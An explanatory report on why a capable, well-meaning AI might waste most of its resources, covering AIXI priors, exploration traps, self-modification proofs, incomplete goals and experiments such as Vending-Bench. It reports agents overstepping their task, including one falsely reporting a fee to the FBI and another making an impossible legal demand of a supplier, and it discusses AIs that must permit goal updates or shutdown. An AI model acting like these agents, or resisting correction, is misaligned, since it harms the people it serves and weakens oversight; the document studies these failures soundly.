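The standards that AIXI meets don't exclude waste. An agent is "Pareto optimal" if no other agent does at least as well in every world and better in some world. Leike and Hutter proved that every agent is Pareto optimal when the worlds include all the computable ones. This is because, wherever two agents first act differently, there is a world that rewards one of them for ever and gives the other nothing. Another standard, "Legg-Hutter intelligence", averages an agent's rewards over all computable worlds, weighted by a prior. Under some priors, an agent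 that does nothing gets almost the highest possible score.

They also found a prior that makes every action equally good throughout AIXI's life, if AIXI cares only about a fixed number of steps. What AIXI does then depends on how its designers told it to break ties.

Engineers might choose a dogmatic prior by accident. Leike and Hutter call their examples unnatural, but they couldn't say what makes a prior natural. A universal prior depends on the choice of programming language, which determines which worlds have short programs. One proposal is to accept only languages that can easily imitate a standard language. But a dogmatic language with ε at 0.05 can do this with only five extra bits, and somebody would still have to justify the standard. Leike and Hutter also mention an earlier attempt to find a natural programming language mathematically, which failed because the required solution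 doesn't exist.

Later work has not removed the problem. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) extended the proof to sets of worlds that don't include the agent's own mixture. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) still cites the dogmatic prior as a notable reason AIXI may never come to act optimally.

Agents can also stop learning under a prior that most people would find reasonable. Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020), in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, describe an agent that chooses between two buttons. The first always gives a reward of 0.5. The second gives nothing until some unknown step and 1 at every step from then on, and the agent starts with a 50% belief that it will never give a reward. Trying the second button at the start is worth it. But if the agent tries it at step 100 and gets nothing, its belief that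 the button will never give a reward rises to about 99%, and it does better to give up. If the button starts giving rewards at step 101, the agent will get half the reward it could for ever. Cohen and colleagues think such caution can be reasonable, given the harm that curiosity can do.

### Learning that must succeed in the end

Engineers can make an agent explore even when it calculates that exploring isn't worthwhile. In Thompson sampling, the agent regularly picks one of its beliefs at random, in proportion to its probability, and acts for a while as if it were true. The idling agent would act on its 5% belief about once in twenty picks, and would soon discover the reward of 1. But if the 95% belief were right, exploring would permanently end all reward.

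Theorists measure the success of exploration in two main ways. One is *regret*, the total reward that the best policy would have collected from the beginning, minus what the agent collected. An agent has "sublinear" regret if its average regret per step, R(T)/T, approaches zero as T grows, where R(T) is the regret after T steps. An AI that earned 0.01 a step where 1 was available would add 0.99 to its regret at every step, so its average would stay at 0.99. A guarantee of sublinear regret would therefore exclude permanent waste, provided the rewards measured the right thing.

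Nobody can give that guarantee for every world. Suppose an agent must choose between two doors, one leading to a reward of 1 forever and the other to a reward of 0 forever, and has no clue which is which. Any rule for choosing will fail badly in at least one of the two possible worlds. Theorists usually avoid the problem by assuming that the agent can get from any state of the world to any other, so it can recover from every mistake. Cohen and colleagues note that agents designed under this assumption are known to fall into traps when traps exist.

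*Asymptotic optimality* asks for less. The agent must eventually do as well as anyone could from its present position, whatever it has lost on the way. Write V* for the best value available after a given history and V for the value the agent will get. A strongly asymptotically optimal agent satisfies

V* − V → 0

with probability 1 in every computable world. For a weakly asymptotically optimal agent, only the average of this difference over time must approach zero. Leike and Hutter listed the strong version as impossible, but *A Strongly Asymptotically Optimal Agent in General Environments* (2019) presented an agent, Inq, that achieves it as long as it looks only a limited distance ahead. Whether a more farsighted agent could do so was left as an open question.

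This standard would exclude the idling agent but still permit a great deal of waste. An AI could irreversibly turn 99% of its resources into useless machines and still meet the standard by making the best use of what was left. It could also waste everything it used in the first billion years, because the guarantee has no deadline.

The exploration it requires is also dangerous. Cohen and colleagues proved that a strongly asymptotically optimal agent must "try everything" repeatedly. If it stopped trying some course of action, it would ignore a possible world in which one more attempt brings the maximum reward forever. No evidence could rule out that world, because it would look just like the real one until the attempt.

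If an action has at least a 1% chance of destroying the agent each time it is tried, the agent's chance of surviving 100 attempts is at most about 37%, and its chance of surviving 1,000 is at most about 0.004%. In the long run, the agent will either be destroyed or lose the ability to destroy itself. Cohen and colleagues call the second outcome incapacitation, and point out that even a pen gives a patient in a mental hospital some capacity for self-destruction. An agent that could not harm itself at all would have lost most of its power to act.

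The proof assumes that no course of action in the real world brings nearly the maximum reward for ever (the "No Heaven" assumption). The result covers any event, not just the agent's own destruction. If a friendly AI of this kind kept getting chances to kill everyone in its care, it would eventually do so. A similar result holds for weakly asymptotically optimal agents, which either cause the event or stop having regular opportunities to cause it.

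As an alternative, Cohen and colleagues designed Mentee, an agent that explores only by handing control to a mentor, such as a human. They proved that, in the long run, Mentee does at least as well as the mentor and almost never needs to hand over control. The proof requires Mentee to look only a limited distance ahead and to start by assigning some probability to the mentor's actual policy. The mentor must also be trustworthy enough not to cause a disaster. If Mentee ran the world's factories with a human mentor, it would eventually waste no more than the mentor would, but it might never discover uses for them that humans wouldn't think to try.

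### Improvement by proof

Perhaps an AI could avoid the risks of exploration by proving that a change is good before making it. Schmidhuber (2003), in *Gödel Machines*, describes a program that can rewrite any part of itself, including the part that looks for improvements. It starts with an ordinary method for acting in the world, along with axioms that describe its hardware, its own code, what it knows about its environment, and its utility function. While it works, it searches for a proof that

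utility of rewriting now > utility of leaving the program as it is.

When the program finds such a proof, it makes the change. If it left itself unchanged, it would continue searching, so the proof also takes into account every better rewrite it might have found by waiting. Schmidhuber therefore calls the change "globally optimal", relative to the axioms and the resources available.

A Gödel machine excludes waste only when it can prove that a better program exists. It must ignore any improvement whose value it can't prove, however likely it is to work. Hospitals adopt treatments after clinical trials, without a proof that they will work. This counts against Schmidhuber's argument that the limit shouldn't worry anyone because humans can't do much without a proof either. A Gödel machine that began by using only 1% of its resources well might never improve, even if its makers could see a change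 that was 99% likely to help.

It may not even be able to approve a new version of itself that works the same way. To trust the new version, the present one must accept that whatever the new version proves is true. Call the present version's axioms T and the new version's T′. For each statement φ, T must be able to prove

"if T′ proves φ, then φ is true".

Now suppose both versions use the same axioms, and let φ be "0 = 1". If T trusts a copy of itself, it can use the fact that 0 doesn't equal 1 to prove that it will never prove "0 = 1", which amounts to proving its own consistency. Kurt Gödel showed in 1931 that no consistent set of axioms strong enough for arithmetic can do this. So either T can't trust a copy of itself, or T is inconsistent and can prove anything, including that a harmful rewrite is an improvement.

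In *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI*, Yudkowsky and Herreshoff (2013) named this the "Löbian obstacle", after a theorem by the logician Martin Löb. *Problems of self-reference in self-improving space-time embedded intelligence* (Fallenstein and Soares, 2014) argues that it applies to Gödel machines. One way around it is to give each new version slightly weaker axioms than the last. An AI that starts seven levels above the weakest axioms can approve only seven rewrites.

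### Leaving the useful act to the next version

Giving an AI more trust in its successors creates the opposite problem. Fallenstein and Soares describe an agent whose only goal is that somebody presses a button, no matter when. At each step it can press the button or leave it, and if it leaves it, an identical version faces the same choice at the next step. The agent leaves the button only if it can prove that the button will get pressed anyway. It reasons as follows:

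1. Suppose I leave the button now.
2. The next version will either press it or leave it.
3. If the next version leaves it, that version must have proved that the button will get pressed anyway.
4. I trust the next version's proofs, so in that case the button will get pressed.
5. The button therefore gets pressed whatever the next version does, and I can safely leave it.

The next version reasons in the same way, and so does every version after it, so none of them ever presses the button. This is the procrastination paradox. Each version relies on the next one's proof, which relies on the version after that. If the agent can't trust its successor's proofs, step 4 fails and it has to press the button itself. Fallenstein and Soares therefore think the Löbian obstacle saves an agent with standard mathematical axioms from the paradox.

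A friendly AI could waste nearly everything this way without a bad goal or a false belief about the outside world. It might use 1% of its resources to run the hospitals and the other 99% to build a better version of itself, which it trusts to use them well. If the better version reasons the same way, nobody ever benefits from the 99%.

Yudkowsky (2013), in *The Procrastination Paradox*, reports a theorem by Herreshoff, Fallenstein and Stuart Armstrong about endless chains of this kind. If each set of axioms in an infinite series extends ordinary arithmetic and proves that all the next set's theorems are true, then every set fits only number systems that contain infinitely large numbers as well as the ordinary 0, 1, 2 and so on. Roughly, the axioms can then prove that the button will be pressed at some step, but that step comes after every step anyone will reach.

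A weaker kind of trust can safely pass down an endless chain. Fallenstein found an infinite series of sets of axioms, each of which proves that the next is reliable, but only about claims of the form "X holds at every time", where a computer can check each time separately. "The AI never destroys the world" can have this form, but "the AI eventually presses the button" can't. So an AI could have good grounds to trust that all its successors will avoid a disaster, but not that any of them will do the useful work.

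Discounting delayed rewards helps. If pressing the button is worth 1% less with each step, a proof that somebody will eventually press it no longer shows that waiting is as good as pressing now. Fallenstein and Soares use discounting in one of their partial solutions because it turns a claim about total value into one that each agent in the chain can pass to the next.

Delay can cause waste even when proof is not a problem. Suppose an AI's resources double every ten years as long as it invests all of them, and it can start spending them on people whenever it likes. Waiting another ten years would always let it do twice as much good, so no starting date is best and it never starts. Leike and Hutter's framework avoids this by limiting the reward at each step and discounting future rewards so that their total is finite. An optimal policy then always exists, but it may still put off spending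 for a very long time if the resources grow faster than the discount reduces their value. A high enough discount rate would end the delay, but even at 1% a year, a life a thousand years from now counts for about 0.00004 of a life today.

Using probabilities instead of proofs doesn't necessarily remove the paradox. Fallenstein and Soares mention a probabilistic system, designed to avoid the Löbian obstacle, in which the paradox came back in almost the same form. In *Understanding Trust*, Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025) are more hopeful about the obstacle itself. They follow Armstrong's observation that Löb's theorem doesn't apply to probabilistic reasoning, and study when an agent that maximizes expected utility would not want to modify itself.

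Their agent chooses the policy it would have wanted to commit to in advance. They assume that a policy's value depends only on what the agent does, not on how it thinks. Under this assumption, any plan that involves self-modification has an equally good alternative with the same outward behaviour and no self-modification, so the agent never strictly prefers to change itself.

A more realistic agent, which chooses one action at a time, requires the further assumption that its separate choices fit together. Demski and colleagues give an example in which they don't. An agent must choose between a red and a green button twice, and the second time it doesn't remember its first choice. It gets $10 for green both times, $5 for red both times and nothing otherwise. If it expects its other choice to be red, it will choose red too, and get $5 instead of $10. Demski and colleagues offer their theorems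 only as sketches, and call one version of the assumption that rules out such cases "bold and unjustifiable".

Better theorems of this kind would show that an AI keeps its goals and its prior as it changes its code. That would help with safety, because an AI that starts out friendly would stay friendly. But an AI that starts out with a dogmatic prior or a desire to compute digits of pi would keep that too.

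### The best program for a given machine

AIXI assumes unlimited computing power, so some of what looks like waste in a real AI might come from its limits. Stuart Russell and Devika Subramanian addressed this in *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents*, published in 1995. They call a program bounded optimal if no other program that can run on the same machine would do better. In symbols, for a machine M, a class of environments E and a utility function U, the best program is

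l* = argmax V(l, M, E, U),

where l ranges over all the programs that M can run and V is the expected utility of running l.

Bounded optimality comes closer to excluding waste than the other standards. If an AI uses 99% of its processors for nothing when a different program would have used them to do more good, the AI isn't bounded optimal. The definition also separates avoidable waste from unavoidable waste. Some problems can't be split among many processors, so the best possible program may leave most of them idle, which wouldn't be a fault in the AI.

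But bounded optimality defines the program people want without giving a way to find it. Russell and Subramanian show how to construct such programs efficiently for one class of designs, but that class is far simpler than an AI that controls the world. A program that is best on average over a class of environments can also be very wasteful in the real one. And if U gives points for digits of pi, the best program will compute them.

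They also define a weaker standard, asymptotic bounded optimality, which they expect to be more practical. A program meets this standard if, on hard enough problems, it would match the best program when run on a machine that is faster by some fixed factor. The factor can be any size, so a program could pass even if it needed 100 times as much computing power as the best one, which is about as inefficient as the AI in the 1% case. Schmidhuber criticizes earlier "optimal" methods for the same reason, because their guarantees could hide enormous constant slowdowns. His machine can remove these slowdowns, but only when it can prove that doing so is useful.

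### A goal with features left out

All these results take the goal as given, but in practice people will probably leave something out of it. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (2018) compares an AI's goal to an employment contract, which can't cover every situation because nobody has the foresight or resources to list them all. It concludes that a perfect statement of what people want is routinely impossible.

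*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) analyzes what happens when an AI pursues such an incomplete goal. In the paper's model, people care about L features of the world, such as health, freedom and variety, and more of each is always better. Resources are limited, so at some point more of one means less of another. The AI's goal includes only J of these features, with J < L.

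The first theorem is that if the world settles into a stable state under the AI's control, every feature missing from the AI's goal ends up at its lowest possible level. Otherwise, the AI could raise its score by moving resources from that feature to one that its goal includes.

How bad this is depends on how low the features can go. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell give the example of a website that recommends content, where people care about four features (advertising revenue, engagement quality, diversity and community well-being). The squares of the four scores can't add up to more than 100, so the best outcome is a score of 5 for each, a total of 20. Suppose the AI's goal includes only revenue and engagement quality, and no score can fall below zero. The AI will raise those two to about 7.1 each and let the others drop to zero, for a total of about 14.1. People lose almost a third of the possible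 value, but the result isn't a disaster.

Their second theorem gives the conditions for a disaster. For every level of value u, the possible states of the world that are worth at least u to people must form a closed and bounded set. Roughly, this means that pushing the world far enough in any direction makes it either impossible or worse than u. This holds, for example, if each feature matters less and less compared with its cost as people get more of it, provided that the features contribute separately to value and cost and that the cost of adding more never approaches zero. If a feature that the goal leaves out can also fall low enough, then pursuing the goal completely will eventually push the outcome below u, however low u is.

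The same kind of omission can therefore produce either an ineffective friendly AI or a near miss. If the makers forget about variety, the worst result may be endless repetition, and people who are otherwise well cared for may still have good lives. Forgetting about pain could lead to outcomes far worse than death. To tell which kind of AI they have built, the makers should consider how bad the outcome could be for each missing feature, as well as how many features are missing.

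The theorem also assumes that the AI pursues its goal to the limit and takes resources from everything else. An AI that had to leave the features missing from its goal as they were would make people better off, if its goal valued the other features correctly. But its makers would have to protect a large set of things they hadn't thought to list.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's other solution is for people to update the goal at regular intervals. At each update, people tell the AI to improve the features that currently matter most relative to the resources needed to improve them. If the AI doesn't change the world too quickly between updates, every step makes people better off. Combining updates with protection for the features missing from the goal leads to the best possible outcome.

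However, one of their assumptions excludes waste. For the updates to work without that protection, the AI has to be "efficient", meaning that everything it takes from one feature goes to the features in its goal. If it isn't efficient, the AI might destroy a great deal of something valuable for a tiny gain, and the best way to guard against the worst case is to switch it off at once. The updates also work only if the AI lets people make them, which depends on the theorems about off-switches discussed later.

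### Two wasteful AIs that meet most of the standards

A wasteful AI can meet nearly all these standards at once. For example, two such AIs might each keep everyone healthy with 1% of their resources. The first understands the world well, but its goal also rewards computing digits of pi. The second has exactly the right goal but a dogmatic prior, so it avoids using the remaining 99% for anything new and runs the same pointless calculation forever.

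| Standard | The AI that values digits | The AI that fears change |
|---|---|---|
| Consistent preferences | Meets it | Meets it |
| Best action given its prior | Meets it | Meets it |
| Asymptotic optimality | Can meet it, judged by its own goal | Fails |
| No wish to modify itself | Can meet it | Can meet it |
| Bounded optimality | Can meet it, judged by its own goal | Can meet it, judged by its own prior |
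| Goal with nothing useless added or valuable left out | Fails | Meets it |

Each of these AIs fails only one test. Requiring a correct goal would exclude the first, and requiring enough exploration would exclude the second. A theory that excludes both would have to require the right goal and sublinear regret, so that the AI's average loss, as people would measure it, approaches zero over time. Even then, the AI could still waste resources for a very long time at the beginning.

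Intelligence cannot replace these assumptions, since AIXI has unlimited computing power and can still idle forever. The guarantee of sublinear regret also assumes that the agent can recover from its mistakes. That is reasonable for a video recommender, whose makers can restore yesterday's version, but much less so for an AI that controls most of the world's factories and power stations, where one failed experiment could do permanent damage.

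## Experiments: wasted effort in present AI models

Present AI models sometimes waste most of their effort when they appear to be trying to do a harmless task. Researchers have seen this in simulated businesses, programming jobs and simple counting questions, and can sometimes measure the waste. The experiments use language models, which write text in small pieces called tokens. Many of the models work as agents, which can also act, for example by sending emails or running programs. None of them controls nearly as many resources as the AI in the 1% case, so the results show how waste can arise but not how much would be lost in that case.

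### Running a vending machine

In *Vending-Bench*, Backlund and Petersson (2025) gave agents a simulated vending machine and $500, and charged them $2 a day. The agents had to email suppliers, order goods, stock the machine, set prices and collect the cash. Each step is easy, but a run could last 2,000 messages and typically used about 25 million tokens. They ran each model five times and had one person do the same job for five hours as a comparison.

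| Agent | Average final worth | Worst run | Share of the run before sales stopped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | $2,218 | $476 | 82% |
| o3-mini | $907 | $369 | 80% |
| Human (one run) | $844 | $844 | 100% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | $594 | $439 | 44% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | $373 | $264 | 13% |
| GPT-4o | $335 | $266 | 50% |

The last column gives a rough upper limit on the useful share, since an agent that has stopped selling achieves nothing for the rest of its run.

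Most failures began with the same small mistake. The agent tried to stock goods on the morning of the supplier's delivery date, but they would arrive later that day. A person would have waited or checked again, but the agents did unproductive things instead. In its shortest run, Claude 3.5 Sonnet announced at message 245 of 1,076 that it was closing the business, then reported the $2 fee to the FBI as a cybercrime. A Claude 3.5 Haiku agent demanded that a supplier pay $30,926.50 within one second over goods that the supplier had in fact sent. An o3-mini agent spent about 1,300 messages describing its next action instead of taking it.

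Nothing in these runs points to a hidden aim. The agents were trying to sell snacks and lost track of how.

The best runs are closer to the 1% case, because useful and useless work went on side by side. Sonnet wrote a long summary of each day's business and never reread any of them. Backlund and Petersson think the writing may have helped it reason, so even the summaries may not have been pure waste.

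A full memory doesn't explain the failures. Sonnet kept selling for an average of 51 days after its memory had filled up, and GPT-4o mini did worse with a larger memory than with a smaller one. Removing the daily fee didn't help GPT-4o mini either. Without it, the model tended to get stuck waiting for the next day.

All these models date from early 2025 or before, so the figures don't show how often today's agents drift. *AutoVend* (2026), which presents a newer vending test, describes a second version of Vending-Bench that lasts a simulated year and has a variant in which several agents compete. It adds that final results alone reveal little about why an agent succeeds or fails. A newer model could therefore earn far more money and still do a lot of useless work.

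### Succeeding one day and failing the next

Agents from 2026 can still pass a task on one attempt and fail it on the next. *AgentLens* (2026) reports five runs of GLM-5.1 under the same conditions on 32 programming tests. The model passed 15 tests every time, failed one every time, and had mixed results on the other 16. The testers chose a mid-range model because they expected its results to vary. Its overall score barely changed between runs, so the total alone would not have revealed the inconsistency.

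Stronger models' results also vary when a task is repeated. *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation* (October 2026) reports that the share of 50 repeated tasks with varying results ranged from 18% for GPT-Sol to 46% for Claude Sonnet. A few tasks accounted for nearly all the variation.

An agent wastes effort when it fails at a task it can do. *Capable but Unreliable* (2026) examined how such attempts go wrong. Successful runs of a task tend to use tools similarly, and failing runs drift away from that pattern gradually, not because of a single early mistake. This held for all 11 model families in the study, assuming that differences between runs are due to chance.

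### Thinking too long

A model can also waste effort within a single answer. A reasoning model writes out its thinking before it replies, and this usually helps. According to *A Survey on Self-Improving Test-Time Intelligence* (2026), extra computing at this stage can improve reasoning substantially and sometimes lets a small model beat a much larger one.

Gema, Hägele and colleagues (2025), in *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute*, looked for tasks on which longer reasoning makes models less accurate. One of their questions mentions an apple and an orange, adds irrelevant statements about probability, and then asks how many fruits there are. The answer is always two. Claude Opus 4 was right nearly every time when it did little or no reasoning, but only 85% to 90% of the time when it reasoned at length. With irrelevant computer code in the question, its accuracy fell to about 80%. With five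 distractions, DeepSeek R1's accuracy fell from 70% on its shortest answers to 30% on its longest. OpenAI's o3 was less affected. In their written reasoning, models considered the simple answer and then went back to the distractions.

But the researchers designed these questions to cause problems, and on standard arithmetic tests the same models stayed accurate however long they reasoned. On logic puzzles, most models did worse on the answers where they happened to reason longest, yet several did better when the researchers told them to reason more. Long reasoning may therefore be a sign that a model is already struggling with a question, rather than the cause of its errors.

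The nine models in the study all date from the first half of 2025, so the percentages may not hold for newer ones. But the study shows that a model can reach the right answer almost immediately and then abandon it after thousands more tokens of reasoning.

### Wrong aims and plain inconsistency

When a model fails, it may be consistently pursuing the wrong thing, or it may just be inconsistent. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, tried to measure how much of each there is. They put the same question to a model at least 30 times and split its error into two parts:

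error = bias² + variance.

Bias is the error in the model's typical answer, and variance is the error that comes from its answers varying between attempts. "Error-incoherence" is the ratio of variance to total error. A model that gives the same wrong answer every time scores 0, and a model whose error is all variance scores 1.

Researchers tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family on science questions, general knowledge, programming and questions about AI safety. The longer the models reasoned or the more actions they took, the larger the share of their error that came from inconsistency. Harder questions take longer, so the researchers also compared longer and shorter attempts at the same question. The longer attempts were about as accurate but much less consistent.

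The LessWrong post *Another short critique of the Anthropic hot mess paper* offers a different explanation. A long chain of reasoning can make more answer choices look plausible than a short one can, so the pattern may come from the questions rather than the models.

The effect of model size was less clear. Larger Qwen3 models were more consistent on easy questions but tended to be less consistent on the hardest ones, though the results there were noisy. The researchers also trained small models to imitate a program that moves step by step towards a target. The larger models were quicker at learning where the target was than at learning to stay on course.

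Critics disputed the claim about size, and their argument is stronger. RobertM (2026), in *Anthropic's “Hot Mess” paper overstates its case*, pointed out that a model with almost no errors could still score as very incoherent, and that a rock would score as perfectly coherent. The “Hot Mess” paper's team conceded that the word "coherence" had misled readers and that some of the writing overstated what the results mean for AI safety.

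Graham, Barsheshat and colleagues (2026), in *An Investigation of Model Coherence*, showed what goes wrong in the arithmetic. In the multiple-choice tests, the score for one question is roughly

(1 − m) / (1 − g),

where m is the share of attempts that give the model's most common answer and g is the share that give the correct one. If a model is right eight times out of nine, m and g are equal and it gets the worst possible score of 1. If it gives the same wrong answer eight times out of nine and the right one once, it scores (1/9) / (8/9), or 0.125.

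This can make better models look worse. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a small model always gives the same wrong answer to 40 questions and gets another 20 wrong a fifth of the time. It averages 44 errors per attempt, of which 4, or 9%, are inconsistent. A larger model always misses five of the 40, always gets the other 35 right, and gets the remaining 20 wrong a tenth of the time. It averages 7 errors, of which 2, or 29%, are inconsistent. The larger model makes fewer errors of both kinds, but the inconsistent share is three times as high. Graham and colleagues measured three model families in four other ways, such as how often two attempts disagree, and found that the largest model in each family was more consistent than the smallest, even on hard questions.

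They also tested 16 models from OpenAI and Anthropic, including the 2026 models Claude Opus 5 and Claude Fable 5. Each model answered each of 175 clear questions 20 times, and another model sorted the answers into incompatible positions. The models averaged about 1.06 positions per question, where 1 means no contradictions. The test counted only glaring contradictions, and most of the models had reasoning switched off, so it doesn't prove that they would stay consistent over a long job.

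A low error-incoherence doesn't rule out waste, though, since an AI that always computed digits of pi would score 0. The measure detects failures like the one Hägele and colleagues describe, in which an AI intends to run a nuclear power plant but gets distracted by French poetry and lets the plant melt down.

Jascha Sohl-Dickstein, one of the paper's authors, suggests a formula that comes closer to measuring the useful share. *Notes on the hot mess theory of AI misalignment* quotes his suggestion that an agent's effective ability is roughly its total ability multiplied by the fraction that it applies coherently. By that rule, an AI that has 1,000 times a rival's ability but wastes 99% of it is still ten times as effective as the rival, even if the rival wastes nothing.

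### Conversations without a task

An AI that needs only 1% of its resources for useful work has the rest free, so it helps to know what models do when they have no task. Anthropic's 2025 system card for Claude Opus 4, which describes the model's testing, reports an experiment in which copies of the model talked to each other freely. In Asterisk's *Claude Finds God*, the experimenter recalls that basically all the conversations turned almost at once to consciousness and philosophy, moved on to spirals of gratitude, and ended in something like spiritual bliss, though nobody had trained the model to do this.

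The model neglected no task in these conversations, so they are weak evidence of waste. The system card's tests that gave the model a specific task or role are stronger evidence. In those tests, the conversation still reached the same state within 50 turns about 13% of the time.

*The Claude Bliss Attractor*, an essay on Astral Codex Ten, compares the conversations to an image generator repeatedly copying its own picture until the picture becomes a caricature. On this view, a slight tendency in each reply grows because every reply builds on the last. An AI that spent years working from its own output could drift in the same way without deciding to change direction.

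The drift depended partly on the set-up. Nautilus' *Why Are These AI Chatbots Blissing Out* reports that when models could end the conversation, they did so after about seven turns, usually before the bliss stage. The models apparently had no strong tendency to continue, and did so in other runs mainly because nothing ended the conversation.

Four later Claude models each still had a favourite topic, but it varied between models. *Open-Ended Self-Interactions*, a summary of more recent tests by Anthropic, covers 200 conversations per model. Consciousness was the main topic in about 72% of Claude Sonnet 4's conversations and 35% of Opus 4's. Claude Opus 4.6 most often talked about whether it was merely performing (46%), and Claude Haiku 4.5 most often talked about the conversation itself (50%).

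### Whether waste shrinks as ability grows

The strongest reason to expect less waste is that AI companies are working hard to remove it, since an agent that strays from its task is no use to customers. *Beyond pass@1* (2026) cites a finding by METR, an organisation that tests AI abilities, that the length of task a model can complete with a 50% success rate doubled every seven months from 2019 to 2024. In January 2026, METR estimated that the doubling time since 2024 was about three months.

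Longer tasks leave less room for drift. Suppose an agent has the same small chance q of going off course at every step and never recovers. It finishes a task of n steps with probability

(1 − q)ⁿ.

To succeed half the time on a 100-step task, an agent can go off course on no more than about 0.7% of steps. For a 1,000-step task, the limit is about 0.07%. To handle tasks ten times as long, an agent must therefore go off course about a tenth as often or recover better. Many of the vending-machine failures also came from a simple mistake about delivery times, which a more capable model should be less likely to make.

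However, people give more capable agents longer jobs. If the drift rate falls to a tenth while jobs become ten times as long, as many jobs fail as before. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested 15 models released over two years. They found that large gains in ability had brought only small gains in reliability, which includes behaving the same way on repeated runs and predicting when a failure is likely.

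Some remedies also work better in tests than in real use. Hägele and colleagues averaged many answers to the same question and found that variance was inversely proportional to the number of answers. But an agent can't average over 30 attempts at an action it can't undo, such as sending an email or demolishing a building. New training can also bring inconsistency back. Graham and colleagues took a version of GPT-4.1 that had learned to write insecure code from other researchers' training data, asked it 20 times who it was, and got five incompatible identities.

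No experiment here tested an AI that could inspect and improve itself, so none shows whether such an AI would still waste effort. The vending-machine agents could do a little of this, since they could keep notes and reread them. Most of the failing runs still didn't recover, but one Gemini 2.0 Flash agent gave up, then hundreds of messages later noticed the date on an old email and started selling again. A more capable AI that read its own records would probably notice 1,300 messages without an action, but it might not object to waste that its goal rewarded.

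## Ethical arguments: how much is lost when most resources are wasted

An AI that wastes 99% of its resources doesn't necessarily lose 99% of the possible value. A family living in one room of a hundred-room mansion may be perfectly happy. The empty rooms matter if using them would have made the family happier, or if other people could have lived in them.

The useful share, x, is 0.01 in the running case, but the value of the outcome, v, depends on what makes a future good:

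- If value grows in proportion to the resources put to good use, v = x = 0.01.
- If value levels off once people have enough, as in v = 1.001x/(x + 0.001), v is about 0.91.
- If value is the product of several features, such as health, freedom and variety, v depends on how well the AI does on each. Ten features that score 0.9 each give 0.9¹⁰, or about 0.35.

Forethought's *No Easy Eutopia*, a 2025 essay by Fin Moorhouse and the philosopher William MacAskill, defines such numbers by comparing a future with a gamble that leads either to the best feasible future or to extinction. A future's v is the chance of winning at which the gamble is exactly as good as having that future for certain. If the future with the wasteful AI has v = 0.91, the gamble is better than keeping the AI only if the chance of winning is above 91%. If v = 0.01, a 2% chance is enough, even though people would die out in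 the other 98% of cases. Moorhouse and MacAskill add that a gamble can have the higher value and still be wrong to take, because it risks other people's lives.

### Value in proportion to resources

A second happy life somewhere else seems to be worth just as much as the first, so twice the resources can support twice the value.

Bostrom (2003), in *Astronomical Waste*, estimated how many lives the universe's unused resources could support. The Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes the Milky Way, has about 10¹³ stars. He assumes that advanced technology could draw enough power from each star for 10⁴² computer operations per second, and that simulating a human brain takes about 10¹⁷. The supercluster could then support

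10¹³ × 10⁴² / 10¹⁷ = 10³⁸ simulated people at a time.

If each simulated person lives for a century, every century of delay means 10³⁸ fewer lives, or about 10²⁹ fewer per second. For readers who doubt that simulated people count, Bostrom also calculates the loss assuming 10 billion biological humans around each star, and it is still more than 10¹³ lives per second. Nobody has built any of this technology, and he says the exact numbers don't matter, only that they are huge.

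An AI that ran the whole supercluster and used 1% of it well would lose 99% of those lives. If it stayed on Earth, v would be far below 0.01, because x measures only the resources the AI controls, while v compares the result with everything people could have reached. Forethought counts about 20 billion galaxies within humanity's eventual reach. By that count, even an ideal society that filled only the Milky Way would achieve one 20-billionth of the best feasible value.

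The useful 1% may also not be put to its best use. Forethought expects some uses to create vastly more value than others, just as a few cities, fortunes and scientific papers are far larger or more influential than the rest. It has little direct evidence for this. In one preliminary survey, over half the respondents called their most intense experience at least twice as intense as their second most intense. But if the best use is 100 times as good as running hospitals, v falls from 0.01 to 0.0001.

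In the *Better futures discussion thread with Fin Moorhouse*, Moorhouse argues that a future worth a hundred-thousandth of the best one could still contain more joy and freedom than all of history so far, so such a small fraction need not mean a barren world.

### Temporary and permanent waste

Bostrom concludes that someone who wants as many happy lives as possible should care far more about safety than about speed, even though his figures seem to call for the fastest possible progress. Galaxies last for billions of years, whereas people can speed up or delay expansion by only years or decades. If the resources last a billion years, raising the chance of survival by one percentage point is worth a delay of 10 million years.

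This is a strong argument for patience if people can eventually repair the wasteful AI. If the repair takes a thousand years, about a millionth of the total value is lost. Shutting the AI down to avoid that loss would not be worth the risk if it raised the probability of extinction by more than one in a million.

Permanent waste is much worse than a delay. *Astronomical waste*, a reference entry on the Effective Altruism Forum, distinguishes the cost of delayed expansion from the cost of failed or flawed expansion. An AI that never improves and never lets anyone replace it makes the expansion permanently flawed. Bostrom defines an existential risk as one that would destroy Earth-originating intelligent life or permanently and drastically curtail its potential. A friendly AI that wasted 99% of all available resources forever would meet that definition even if it kept everyone safe.

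Such an AI could be worse than having no AI in charge, even if it guaranteed humanity's survival. In *Better Futures*, MacAskill (2025) gives an illustration close to his own views, in which humanity has an 80% chance of surviving this century and, if it does, a future 10% as good as the best one. On these numbers, which are guesses, the expected value is 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.08. An AI that guaranteed survival but kept the future at 1% as good as the best one forever would be worth 0.01, an eighth as much.

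Using the same figures, MacAskill calculates that raising the value of a surviving future from 10% to 12.5% would do as much good as removing every threat to survival. Small repairs to a wasteful AI could be as valuable. Raising x from 0.01 to 0.02 would double v, although the AI would still waste 98% of its resources.

### Value that levels off

Most people would find these conclusions hard to accept. Moorhouse and MacAskill describe a "common-sense utopia" in which a hundred billion people live wonderfully happy lives, free to do almost anything that doesn't harm others. War has ended and nature has recovered. In their summary of the essay, *How hard to achieve is eutopia?* (MacAskill and finm, 2025), they compare this future with a gamble that has a 10% chance of the best future and a 90% chance of extinction within a few hundred years. They say their intuitions strongly favour the certain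 utopia, but they argue that those intuitions are mistaken.

The formula v = 1.001x/(x + 0.001) expresses the ordinary view, where x is the share of resources used well and v is the share of possible value achieved. The first 0.1% of the resources brings half of the possible value, and the first 1% brings 91%. Doubling the useful share to 2% raises v only to about 0.95. If this is right, the wasteful AI already achieves most of the possible value, and people would need a very safe replacement to justify shutting it down.

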